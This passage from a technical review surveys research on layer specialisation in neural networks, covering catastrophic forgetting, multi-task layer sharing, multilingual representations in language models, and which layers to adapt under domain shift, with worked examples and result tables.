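Harun and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis to say that the extractor gets longer as the training data become more diverse, until no tunnel is left. So a tunnel is unlikely to explain why the upper layers were task-specific in the 2014 transplant experiment, which used only eight layers and 500 classes. Training details also matter. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) found that networks whose raw class scores are small at the start of training end up with more compressed representations and generalise worse to other kinds of data.

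### Where forgetting arises

A network that learns one task and then another usually gets much worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Identifying the layers responsible is another way to find where a network holds task-specific information. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes and trained a shared body on them in sequence, with a separate head for each. In three network designs, the lower layers' activations hardly changed during the second task, as measured by CKA, while the upper layers' changed a lot. Freezing the lowest layers barely affected learning of the second task. The most direct evidence was that returning the highest layers to the weights they had after the first task recovered much of the lost accuracy, far more than restoring the same number of the lowest layers.

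Two common remedies for forgetting are to rehearse stored examples of the old task and to penalise weights for moving away from their old values. Both worked mainly by stabilising the upper layers. However, Ramasesh and colleagues give an example in which a third method tolerates arbitrarily large changes in those layers without forgetting.

They also worked out how forgetting depends on the similarity of the tasks, using a simplified network whose body stays fixed after the first task. One training step on the second task changes the score f for an old image x by

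Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) ∂L/∂f(x′)

where the sum runs over the new images x′, η is the learning rate, L is the loss and Θ(x, x′) is the overlap between the features of the two images. If old and new images share no features, Θ is zero and the network forgets nothing. If the two tasks are identical, the second only continues the training of the first. Forgetting should therefore be worst for tasks of intermediate similarity, and their experiments bore this out.

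Masarczyk and colleagues disagree about the layers. They saved the extractor and tunnel after each task and tested every combination of the two. Harun and colleagues repeated this with a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes, split into two tasks of 50. The table gives accuracy (%) on the first task.

| Extractor saved after | Tunnel saved after | 19-layer network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, 32-pixel images | ResNet-18, 224-pixel images |
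|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Task 1 | 92.0 | 64.0 | 74.4 |
| Task 1 | Task 2 | 92.5 | 37.6 | 54.3 |
| Task 2 | Task 1 | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.6 |
| Task 2 | Task 2 | 50.8 | 20.4 | 20.4 |

In the CIFAR-10 network, the tunnels were interchangeable and all the forgetting took place in the extractor. Masarczyk and colleagues attribute the conflict with Ramasesh and colleagues' results to network size, because the 13-layer network in the Ramasesh study had a quarter of the usual width, which left little capacity to spare for a tunnel. They also found that tunnels were interchangeable only when the tasks had equal numbers of classes. When the numbers differed, only the tunnel trained on more classes served both tasks.

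Harun and colleagues correctly conclude from the ResNet results that the tunnel is task-specific, because performance fell 20 to 26 points when it was swapped. But the extractor matters more in their results. Restoring only the old extractor recovered 17 points on small images and 34 on large ones, while restoring only the old tunnel recovered 9 and 1. The extractor covers the first 13 or 14 of 17 layers, including many that Ramasesh and colleagues would count as upper. Forgetting therefore probably arises well above the bottom of the network but is not concentrated in the last few layers.

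### What would change with the objective

Language models have no class labels of this kind. Most are trained autoregressively, to predict each token (a word or word fragment) from the ones before it. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the activations of every layer in several such models, and in the bidirectional model BERT, for 32 tasks of classifying, clustering and ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) found that activations from a middle layer also worked best for condensing a prompt, although this comparison used simple tasks and a single pass through the training data.

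Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised to the training objective, and they tested this on five vision models. In four of them, probe accuracy on ImageNet rose up to the last layer. One of these was trained on labels and the other three without them, for example by filling in hidden patches. The fifth, AIM, predicts image patches in sequence as a language model predicts words, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers. This suggests that the autoregressive objective is the cause, but AIM is only one model. The labelled model's accuracy would also be expected to rise, because its training resembled the test. BERT, which is not autoregressive, also had intermediate layers that outperformed its last.

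Compression does not always harm transfer. The autoregressive models compress the tokens of a prompt into fewer directions in their middle layers, where Skean and colleagues found the best features. In a classifier's tunnel, however, compression goes with worse transfer. The two measurements differ, since the first concerns tokens within a prompt and the second concerns images across a collection. Transfer seems to depend more on which information a layer discards than on how much.

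The loss of detail within classes therefore comes largely from the objective. If the cat, dog and car classifier had been trained with separate labels for tabbies and Siamese, the same pressure that merged them would have pushed them apart. The depth of the most useful layer also depends on the objective, and on the diversity of the data. The early settling of the lower layers looks more robust. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues saw it in recurrent networks as well as image classifiers, and Skean and colleagues saw the earliest layers of a language model change very little after the first phase of training. First-layer image features also look much alike whatever the objective, so the early settling probably depends more on the layers' position and on gradient descent than on the objective.

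## Which layers several tasks can share

In the experiments with copied layers, a network learned one task before its layers were reused for another. Multi-task learning trains on all the tasks at once, so an engineer has to decide beforehand which layers they will share. The usual choice assumes that the layer-specialisation hypothesis is true. Several groups have instead used data to determine which layers to share, and their results only partly fit the hypothesis.

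### One body, several branches

Caruana's networks had one hidden layer, which all the tasks shared, and a separate output for each task. One of them learned to steer from simulated strips of road 32 pixels wide, along with eight related tasks, such as locating the road's edges. Its steering error was 16% lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone, although both saw the same images and differed only in the extra labels. Individual units could still specialise, because training can keep a task's weights on an unhelpful unit close to zero.

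With a single hidden layer, the question of depth does not arise. Deep networks usually apply the same idea as hard parameter sharing, where all tasks use the same lower layers and each task has its own branch above them. Training minimises a joint loss:

L = Σ w_i L_i(θ_sh, θ_i)

Here θ_sh is the set of shared lower weights, θ_i is the set of weights in task i's branch, L_i is that task's loss, and w_i is how much the task counts, which is often the same for all tasks. Each branch learns only from its own task, while the shared layers learn from the weighted sum of every task's gradient.

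The design assumes that some features near the input will serve every task unchanged, and that the layers above the split can handle everything the tasks need to do differently. A branch cannot recover anything that the shared layers have discarded. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Fully-adaptive Feature Sharing in Multi-Task Networks with Applications in Person Attribute Classification*, give this assumption as the reason most designs share the bottom layers. If it fails for some tasks, sharing can make them perform worse than separate training would, which researchers call negative transfer. Caruana found that adding an output made a model of pneumonia risk less accurate for high-risk patients. He also found that performance often dropped if the shared layer was much smaller than the separate networks' hidden layers combined, which suggests that tasks gain from sharing when the network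 also has room for features they don't share.

### Letting the data choose the split

Misra, Shrivastava and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-stitch Networks for Multi-task Learning*, trained every possible split of an eight-layer image network between shared and task-specific layers, for two pairs of tasks. The first pair was naming the object at each pixel (segmentation) and predicting which way the surface there faces (surface normals). Splitting at the fourth convolutional layer worked best for both of these tasks.

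The other pair of tasks was detecting objects and predicting their attributes, such as having a wheel. Attribute prediction scored 61.0 out of 100 with a split at the second layer and 59.7 with a split just below the head. With the same splits, detection scored 44.6 and 44.8, compared with 44.9 for a network trained on detection alone. The best split therefore seems to depend on the tasks, but this pair is weak evidence because the detection scores barely differ and the paper's introduction reverses which split is better for each task.

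Trying every split soon becomes impractical, so Misra and colleagues made the amount of sharing something the network learns. They gave each task its own network and joined the two at several layers with cross-stitch units. Each unit takes an activation x_A from task A's network and the matching activation x_B from task B's, and passes on two mixtures:

x̃_A = α_AA x_A + α_AB x_B

x̃_B = α_BA x_A + α_BB x_B

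The four α values form a two-by-two matrix, which gradient descent adjusts along with the other weights. If x_A is 2 and x_B is 6, a matrix with 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 off it passes 2.4 and 5.6 to the next layers, so each task mostly keeps its own feature. With 0.5 everywhere, both receive 4 and the feature is fully shared. With zeros off the diagonal, the networks are separate at that layer.

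On segmentation and surface normals, the fifth layer's cross-stitch units learned to give more weight to each task's own features, whatever values they started from. This is consistent with the fourth layer being the best place to split the network. The cross-stitched network slightly outperformed the best split on both tasks. On the other pair, attribute prediction rose from 60.9 to 63.0 and detection only from 44.9 to 45.2. Mixing helped most where labels were scarce, with a gain of 4.6 points on the ten attributes with the fewest examples. However, cross-stitching requires a whole network for every task.

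Lu and colleagues looked for something smaller. They started with a thin network in which 40 tasks, each a yes-or-no question about a photograph of a face, shared everything but the output. Their algorithm then worked downwards from the output, grouping similar tasks into branches at each layer and stopping when further branches would cost more than they were worth. It called an example difficult for a task if the error on it was at least that task's average, and defined the affinity of two tasks as

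P(difficult for both) + P(easy for both)

If 20 photographs in 100 are difficult for both tasks and 50 are easy for both, the affinity is 0.7. The resulting groups were often intuitive, such as "5 o'clock shadow", "bushy eyebrows" and "no beard". One branched network reached 90.9% accuracy with 2.1 million weights, compared with 91.4% for a standard network with 134 million. When the researchers reassigned tasks to the wrong branches, accuracy fell for most of those tasks. Three tasks improved markedly, all from the most crowded branch, where they had shared filters with many others.

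Vandenhende, Georgoulis and colleagues (2019), in *Branched Multi-Task Networks*, measured task similarity from features. They trained one network per task and, at several depths, recorded how differently it represented the two images in each pair. Two tasks are similar at a given depth if their networks rank the pairs alike, which is close to the idea behind CKA. The method then searches every tree-shaped network within a size limit for the one that best keeps dissimilar tasks in separate branches.

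When three ResNet-50 networks were each trained on a different street-scene task, the similarity between them fell from each block to the next, as the hypothesis predicts. However, all three had started from the same ImageNet weights. Fine-tuning often changes the lower layers least, so those layers might have been similar because of their shared starting point, even if training from scratch would have produced different features for each task.

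Branching made sharing less harmful, but the branched networks still did worse than separate ones. On the street scenes, the fully shared network did 3.3% worse than separate networks on average, and the best branched one did 1.0% worse with 16% fewer weights. On five indoor-scene tasks that differed more from one another, the fully shared network did 22.5% worse and the best branched one 4.9% worse. Cross-stitch units did 0.4% better than separate networks on the street scenes but 32.3% worse on the indoor ones.

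Later methods learn the tree directly, without calculating similarities first, according to the survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020). But a tree always shares its lowest layers, and tasks that branch apart never rejoin, so none of these methods could discover that two tasks need different lower layers and the same upper ones.

### Simple tasks at lower layers

All of these designs place every task's output at the top of the network. Søgaard and Goldberg (2016), in *Deep multi-task learning with low level tasks supervised at lower layers*, moved one task's output to a lower layer. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, to label each word's part of speech while also learning a harder grammatical task, such as dividing the sentence into short phrases (chunking). Attaching the part-of-speech output to the lowest layer was consistently better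 than attaching it to the highest.

Søgaard and Goldberg argue that the higher-level task can then build on the shared representation of the simpler one. In "the dog chased a ball", a layer that receives "the" marked as a determiner and "dog" as a noun needs little more processing to group them as a phrase. The result fits a view of depth as a sequence of processing steps, where a task belongs at the layer that has done enough processing for it. It also complicates the term "task-specific", since the task supervised at the lowest layer produced features that another task could use.

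### When gradients conflict

Negative transfer can arise during training when two tasks pull the same weights in opposite directions. Let g_A and g_B be the two tasks' gradients for a shared layer. A small step that follows task A alone, with learning rate η, changes task B's loss by about

−η g_A · g_B

The gradients of tasks A and B conflict if the cosine of the angle between them is negative. Their dot product is then also negative, so a small gradient step that lowers A's loss raises B's loss.

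For example, a shared layer with two weights might have gradients g_A = (4, 1) for task A and g_B = (−1, 1) for task B. Their dot product is −4 + 1 = −3 and their cosine similarity is −0.51. Training on either task alone would lower the second weight, but training on A would lower the first weight and training on B would raise it. Joint training uses the average gradient, (1.5, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers A's loss by about 0.7 and raises B's by 0.05, because A's gradient is larger and dominates the average.

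If each task has its own copy of the first weight and the tasks still share the second, each copy is updated only for its own task, and A's loss falls by about 1.7 and B's by 0.2. Sharing the second weight caused no problem, so separating the whole layer would only have used more weights.

In *Recon*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) apply this remedy to whole layers. They train the fully shared network for a while and count, for each layer, how often the cosine between two tasks' gradients falls below a threshold. They give each task its own copy of the layers with the highest counts, then train the new network from scratch. The table shows the average change in performance relative to a separate network for each task, so a negative number means sharing hurt performance.

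| Image collection | Tasks | Shared weights made task-specific | Fully shared | After Recon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Fashion+MNIST | 2 | 1.42% | −0.94% | −0.33% |
| CelebA | 40 | 1.46% | +0.55% | +1.92% |
| CityScapes | 2 | 12.77% | −79.32% | −12.63% |
| NYUv2 | 3 | 0.26% | +0.75% | +4.14% |
| PASCAL-Context | 4 | 9.80% | −4.82% | −0.66% |

The gains are consistent and required separate copies of less than 13% of the shared weights. The CityScapes figures are less dramatic than they look, because almost all of the loss in performance comes from one of four measures, the relative error in estimating depth, which was 30 for a separate network, 116 for the fully shared one and 43 after Recon. The two segmentation measures hardly differed.

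Recon's choice of layers did not follow depth. On Multi-Fashion+MNIST, giving tasks their own copies of the first or last layers, instead of the layers with the most conflict, lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.66 percentage points and produced larger networks. The 25 layers that Recon separated in a ResNet-18 on this dataset hold only 1.4% of the shared weights, so they cannot include the large convolutional layers in the last stage, each of which holds around 10% or more. Under the simple form of the hypothesis, those large layers should be among the ones where tasks most need separate copies.

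The layers where tasks' gradients conflicted seemed to depend mainly on the network's design. For a ResNet-18, they were the same on faces (CelebA) as on pictures of digits and clothes. For another design, 38 of 40 matched between street and indoor scenes, and for a third, 17 of 25. Misra and colleagues found instead that the best split depends on the tasks, but they compared accuracy after a clean split at a single depth, whereas the gradient study counted opposing gradients in layers at any depth.

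The number of gradient conflicts in a layer is still an imperfect guide to whether tasks can share it. Shi and colleagues also gave tasks separate copies of weights chosen at random. On Multi-Fashion+MNIST this cut severe conflicts by 40%, but in two of three random draws the network did worse on both tasks than the fully shared one. Methods that adjust conflicting gradients before each update barely reduced the number of conflicts, but some still improved accuracy.

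### Many tasks in one language model

A language model usually has no task-specific branches. The instruction in the prompt determines the task, and every task uses the same weights and the same head. Layers can therefore specialise only through their activations, which vary with the instruction.

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer* (not the paper by Skean and colleagues with the same short title), looked for such specialisation in Llama 2 7B, a language model with 32 layers. They fine-tuned one copy on more than 60 tasks together and a separate copy on each task alone. They used CKA to compare the multi-task model with each single-task model on that task's prompts. High similarity means the multi-task model represents the task much as the single-task model does.

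They divided the layers into three groups:

- In layers 1 to 9, the multi-task model was often less similar to the specialists than the original model was. Zhao and colleagues call these layers shared, on the view that training on many tasks made their features more general.
- In layers 10 to 15, it became highly similar to all the specialists, so these are transition layers.
- In layers 16 to 32, it stayed similar to them, and the paper calls these refinement layers.

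The evidence is better for the transition than for sharing. From about layer 10, prompts from different kinds of task formed more distinct clusters than in the original model, and the activations varied in more directions. By contrast, in the tunnel of an image classifier, activations vary in fewer directions in the upper layers.

In the first nine layers, however, a lower CKA score shows only that the models differ. The specialists had barely changed there, so the multi-task model must have changed more. Its features could be more general as a result, but it also trained for up to 100,000 steps, compared with at most 10,000 for the specialists, so longer training may explain some of the difference. Only a test with copied and frozen layers could show whether the features are more general.

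The map also applied only partly to new tasks. Zhao and colleagues could not identify transition layers on seven tasks that the multi-task model had not trained on. They studied one model and fine-tuned it with LoRA, so the exact boundaries probably apply only to that model and its training tasks.

### Many languages in one model

When a model answers the same question in French and in Chinese, the input and output differ, but much of the computation in between could be the same. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes recent studies suggesting that early layers convert the input into a representation shared between languages, middle layers process that representation, and late layers convert the result into the output language.

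*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compares sentences with their translations by checking whether each sentence has the same five nearest neighbours in both languages. In two models with eight billion weights, this similarity between English and other languages peaked in the middle layers.

Languages can share a model's middle layers even when no language dominates its training data. In models trained mainly on English, such as Llama 2, the middle layers map text into a space of concepts aligned with English, according to work by Wendler and colleagues that *LangFIR* (2026) summarises. This could be because models convert everything into the language they know best. But *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also found a shared space in a small GPT-2 model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Its features were most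 multilingual in layers 5 and 6 and less so in earlier and later layers. The paper concludes that the shared space is a fundamental property of the architecture, but one small model is not enough to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training objective.

If this picture is right, the lowest layers are not the most general ones. This can still fit with the image experiments, because most of them compared tasks whose inputs were all photographs, and edges are useful in any photograph. French and Chinese words have much less in common on the surface, so the model has to do language-specific processing before it reaches anything the two languages can share. The order from general to specific would then apply to tasks with similar inputs. When the inputs differ, tasks may be able to share the middle layers most. A branching tree cannot represent that arrangement, but cross-stitch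 units and Recon can, since both allow tasks to separate at a low layer and share a higher one.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports results that look more like the original bottom-to-top order than specialisation at both ends. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, it identified 540 features specific to one language, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

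In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) studied the same model and found language-specific information throughout it. They took 400,000 sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French versions, averaged each sentence's activations, and calculated the centre of each language's cluster. At layers 1, 8 and 16, 98% to 99% of sentences were closest to the centre of their own language, though the clusters overlapped slightly more at layer 8. They also found that language identity was easy to recover throughout the model in an experiment with more than 200 languages.

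These results are compatible with shared middle layers. Suppose a layer has two units, and English sentences about a cat, a dog and a tax return give the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (5, 0). Their Spanish translations give (0, 10), (1, 10) and (5, 10). In both languages, the sentence about the dog is the nearest neighbour of the one about the cat, so a comparison of neighbours finds perfect agreement. The second unit also always identifies the language, as Martins and Dunn would find. A later layer that reads only the first unit would treat the two languages identically, and one that reads the second could determine the language of the answer. A layer can therefore carry information specific to one task and still perform computation that all the tasks share. Detecting that information does not show which parts of it the next layer uses.

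## Which layers to adapt when the input domain changes

When tasks have very different inputs, such as French and Chinese text, the lowest layers may not be the best ones to share. Domain adaptation is a simpler case of this problem because only the inputs change. In the most common version, a network has many labelled examples from a source domain, such as product photographs from a shop's website, but only unlabelled examples from a target domain, such as webcam pictures of the same kinds of product. Ordinary fine-tuning needs labels, so it cannot use the webcam pictures. Engineers also cannot compare choices of layers by their accuracy in the target domain, because measuring it requires labels too. Many relied on the layer-specialisation hypothesis instead.

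### A bound on the error in the new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on source data will do well on target data. They proved that for any classifier h from a set H of candidates,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ*

- ε_T(h) is the share of target examples that h gets wrong.
- ε_S(h) is the share of source examples that h gets wrong, which the source labels make easy to estimate.
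- d(S, T) is the distance between the domains, as seen by the classifiers in H. For any two of them, compare how often they disagree on source examples with how often they disagree on target examples. The distance is twice the largest gap that any pair shows, and estimating it takes no labels.
- λ* is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can reach. If it is large, no candidate suits both domains. Estimating it requires target labels.

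When the errors and the distance come from a finite sample, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the sample grows.

Suppose h gets 4% of the source examples wrong. The pair of classifiers whose disagreement rate differs most between the domains disagrees on 5% of source examples and 25% of target examples, so half the distance is 0.20. The best joint classifier gets 1% of the examples in each domain wrong, so λ* is 0.02. The bound then guarantees a target error of at most 4% + 20% + 2% = 26%.

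The same bound applies if the classifier is a head that takes a network's features as input. If the body gives source and target images the same distribution of activations, the distance is zero, and the target error is at most the source error plus λ*. Such features are called domain-invariant, and training a network to produce them is called alignment. Alignment methods reduce the first two terms of the bound and assume that the third, λ*, stays small.

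### Freezing, fine-tuning and aligning by depth

Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, based their method directly on the 2014 results with copied layers. They started with AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, and treated its layers in three ways:

- They froze layers 1 to 3, on the grounds that their features are general.
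- They fine-tuned layers 4 and 5 on the labelled source images, because these features transfer slightly less well.
- They trained layers 6 to 8 on the source labels too, but also penalised any difference between the activations of source and target images.

The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), added up over the three upper layers:

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2 E[k(s, t)]

Here s and s′ are a layer's activations for two random source images, t and t′ are its activations for two random target images, and E is the average over such pairs. The kernel k measures the similarity of two activations x and y as exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ), which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The formula compares similarity within each domain with similarity between the two domains, and it is zero only when the activations have the same distribution in both.

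For example, a unit might output −1 for half the source images and 1 for the other half, but 0 for every target image. Its average is 0 in both domains, so comparing averages would miss the difference. With γ = 1, the average similarity is 0.51 within the source domain, 1 within the target domain and 0.37 between them, which gives an MMD² of 0.77. The result depends on γ, so Long and colleagues combined kernels with many values of γ.

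They tested the method on Office-31, which has 4,652 images of 31 kinds of object from Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Averaged over the six pairs of domains, accuracy was 70.1% for AlexNet fine-tuned without alignment, 71.1% with only layer 7 aligned, 71.3% with only layer 8, and 72.9% with all three upper layers aligned. Almost all the gain came on pairs that included the Amazon images, such as Amazon to webcam, where accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.5%. Accuracy on the webcam and SLR pairs was already above 95% without alignment.

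These results support aligning several upper layers instead of one, but they don't show that the lower layers should be frozen, because Long and colleagues did not try adapting them. Their reason for freezing those layers is also doubtful. Yosinski and colleagues measured how specific each layer was to a task by changing the classes and keeping the inputs as ImageNet photographs. In domain adaptation the classes stay the same and the images change, and a layer that works for any set of classes may still work badly on images from a different camera.

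### Reversing a gradient

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, measured the distance between domains with a second classifier. The body feeds two branches. One predicts the label and learns from source images, while the other, the domain classifier, learns to tell whether an image comes from the source or the target. The body learns to help the first and hinder the second:

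θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

Here θ_f stands for the body's weights, μ is the learning rate, L_y is the loss on labels, L_d is the loss of the domain classifier and λ sets the weight of the domain loss. Ordinary training would add the two gradients. The minus sign instead moves the body towards features that increase the domain classifier's loss, while the classifier is still trained to reduce it. If even a good domain classifier cannot separate the two sets of features, the distance in the bound is small.

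Ganin and Lempitsky implemented the minus sign with a gradient reversal layer between the body and the domain classifier. The layer passes activations forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. If a body weight has a label gradient of 0.5 and a domain gradient of 0.2, then with λ = 1 the combined gradient is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 instead of 0.7. They raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 because the domain classifier's signal is noisy early in training.

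In AlexNet, the domain classifier is attached to an added 256-unit layer just after layer 7. In the smaller networks, it sits above two or three convolutional layers. The reversed gradient can change any trainable layer below the classifier, so the attachment point determines where the domains have to match but leaves gradient descent to determine which layers change. *Multi-layer Domain Adaptation for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) instead describes a network with a domain classifier on every layer's feature map, with larger classifiers at higher layers.

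The table shows accuracy (%) in the target domain.

| Source and target | Source images only | With reversed gradient | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits to the same digits over colour photographs | 57.5 | 81.5 | 98.9 |
| Computer-generated numbers to photographed house numbers | 86.7 | 90.5 | 92.4 |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 59.2 | 71.1 | 99.5 |
| Computer-generated traffic signs to real ones | 74.0 | 88.7 | 99.9 |

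When adapting from Amazon to webcam images in Office-31, the method reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for the best earlier method in the comparison. It did not improve a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, which vary far more than the handwritten digits.

### Aligned features can still give wrong answers

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) that features that match across domains and a low source error do not guarantee a low target error. In their counterexample, each input is a single number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct on both domains.

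Suppose the body adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly over the range from 0 to 1, so they are perfectly aligned. However, above 0.5 every source label is 1 and every target label is 0, and below 0.5 the labels are reversed. Any prediction the head makes is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a head that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target example. Alignment has raised λ* from 0 to 1, and this increase can't be detected without target labels.

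Zhao and colleagues also proved that alignment limits accuracy when the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains. Suppose half the source images and 90% of the target images are cats, and the rest are dogs. If the features match exactly, the head answers "cat" equally often in both domains. A head that classifies every source image correctly answers "cat" half the time, so it gets at least 40% of the target images wrong. Answering "cat" more often would only move errors from the target to the source. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) adds that this limit holds for any algorithm.

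Siry, Hémadou and colleagues (2021), in *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation*, showed the damage in a case that needed no adaptation. Both domains consisted of handwritten digits, but each digit made up 10% of the source and between 5% and 20% of the target. A network trained on the source alone classified 99% of the target correctly, while one trained with the reversed gradient classified only 67% correctly. A looser alignment method, which assumes that images of the same class form clusters, reached 97%.

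They argue that alignment often works in practice because of inductive biases from other sources, such as pre-training and the network's design. When a ResNet-18 was trained on Amazon images and tested on webcam images, for instance, pre-training on ImageNet raised its accuracy from 27% to 88% without any alignment. Adding the reversed gradient raised accuracy to 33% without pre-training but lowered it to 84% with pre-training. Some of the gains attributed to alignment at the upper layers may therefore come from features that the network already had.

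### Domain information at every depth

Many networks use batch normalisation. During training, it subtracts the mean of each unit's activations and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another. At test time, it normally uses the mean and standard deviation from the training data.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, suspected that batch normalization statistics hold information about the domain. They passed images of the same classes from Caltech-256 and Bing image search through a network in batches of 64 and recorded the means and variances in a layer. A linear classifier could tell from these almost perfectly which collection a batch came from. The batches formed separate clusters in both a shallow and a deep layer, so Li and colleagues concluded that adapting only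 the output layer is not enough.

AdaBN leaves every weight unchanged and recomputes the batch normalisation statistics on unlabelled target images. Suppose a unit's activations have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on the source images, but a new, darker camera shifts these to 6 and 1. An activation of 7 is high for the new camera. The old statistics would normalise it to (7 − 10)/2 = −1.5, giving the next layer a low value, whereas the new ones normalise it to (7 − 6)/1 = 1.

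On Office-31, AdaBN raised average accuracy only from 75.5% to 76.7%. Accuracy rose 3.9 points from Amazon to webcam but fell slightly on the two pairs with Amazon as the target. AdaBN helped much more in detecting clouds in satellite images, where the target images came from satellites with different sensors. The overlap between predicted and true cloud regions rose from 39.0% to 64.5% for one satellite and from 14.5% to 29.7% for another. These gains show that a very simple change can undo much of a shift, but they don't show which layers mattered, because AdaBN corrects all the layers at once.

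Rozantsev, Salzmann and Fua (2016), in *Beyond Sharing Weights for Deep Domain Adaptation*, did compare layers. They gave each domain its own copy of the network and let some layers differ between the copies while the others shared weights. A penalty kept the differing layers close to a simple rescaling of each other:

penalty = exp(‖a θ_s + b − θ_t‖²) − 1

where θ_s and θ_t are one layer's weights in the two copies, and a and b are two numbers learned for that layer. They trained every combination of shared and separate layers and kept the one with the lowest MMD between the two copies' outputs. The best combination differed between problems:

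- To detect drones in real images using mostly computer-generated ones, it was best to separate the lower layers. The paper is inconsistent about whether this means the first two or the first three.
- For Amazon and webcam images, separating the last two layers before the head gave the lowest MMD.
- For two collections of handwritten digits, separating every layer was best.

The drone networks adapted using 200 labelled real images of drones. They scored 0.732 out of 1 for average precision, compared with 0.664 for a network that shared all its weights and 0.575 for one trained only on real images. When adapting from Amazon to webcam images, combining separate layers with the reversed gradient gave 76.0% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for the reversed gradient alone. Choosing layers by MMD is risky, given the counterexample of Zhao and colleagues. When Rozantsev and colleagues checked the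 choice for drones against labelled images, it was the second best of all the combinations. That is a good result, but it does not show whether MMD chose well for the other two problems.

### Tuning one block at a time

The most direct evidence about where a change helps comes from the surgical fine-tuning experiments of Lee and colleagues, which went well beyond corrupted images. They tuned one block at a time on seven datasets, which they sorted by the kind of shift:

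- In an input-level shift, the pictures are corrupted, for example by noise or blur.
- In a feature-level shift, the classes are the same but their members differ, so "vegetables" covers different vegetables.
- In an output-level shift, the link between features and labels changes. In CIFAR-Flip, label 0 becomes 9, label 1 becomes 8 and so on. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the source labels go along with an irrelevant attribute (in CelebA, hair colour with gender), and the target data break this link.

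The table gives accuracy (%) on the target. The last column shows the result of tuning each block separately and choosing the best with held-out target data.

| Dataset | Kind of shift | Best part to tune | No tuning | All layers | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | Input | First block | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet-C | Input | First block | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Living-17 | Feature | Middle block | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
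| Entity-30 | Feature | Middle block | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-Flip | Output | Last layer | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| Waterbirds | Output | Last layer | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | Output | Last layer | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

The largest gain, almost 8 points, was on a shift that the researchers created by relabelling images. The gain on Living-17 is smaller than the measurement uncertainty. The pattern in which block is best to adapt is more impressive than the size of most of the gains.

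They also tested two natural shifts on a vision transformer. Camelyon17 has medical images from hospitals with different lighting. Tuning only the embedding layer, the first in the network, gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for all layers and 87.5% for the last three attention blocks. FMoW has satellite images of buildings whose shapes and spacing differ by region. Tuning only the last three blocks did best there, with 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all layers and 36.0% for the embedding layer. With a different optimiser, the pattern was similar but the gaps were smaller.

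In a controlled test, they added noise to the weights of one part of a trained network, so the location of the problem was known in advance, and then tuned one part at a time. With noise in the first block, tuning that block brought accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for tuning everything and 33.7% for tuning only the last layer. When the noise was in any of the other three parts, tuning the damaged part was also at least as good as tuning everything. Tuning a different part could work as well, though. With noise in the last layer, tuning the third block gave 92.0% and tuning the last layer gave 91.8%.

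Lee and colleagues argue that training fewer weights can work better because, when target data are scarce, full fine-tuning changes layers that were already nearly right and so loses what they had learned from the source data. On CIFAR-C, tuning only the first block helped even with one labelled image per class, and its advantage shrank as the number of images grew.

Their experiments without labels show the same loss. They used MEMO, a method that adjusts the weights on each test image to make the network's averaged prediction more confident. When the changes accumulated from image to image, adapting all layers on ImageNet-C reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while adapting only the first block raised it to 49.0%. When the network returned to its original weights after each image, adapting all layers gave 47.8% accuracy, slightly better than the 46.7% from adapting only the first block.

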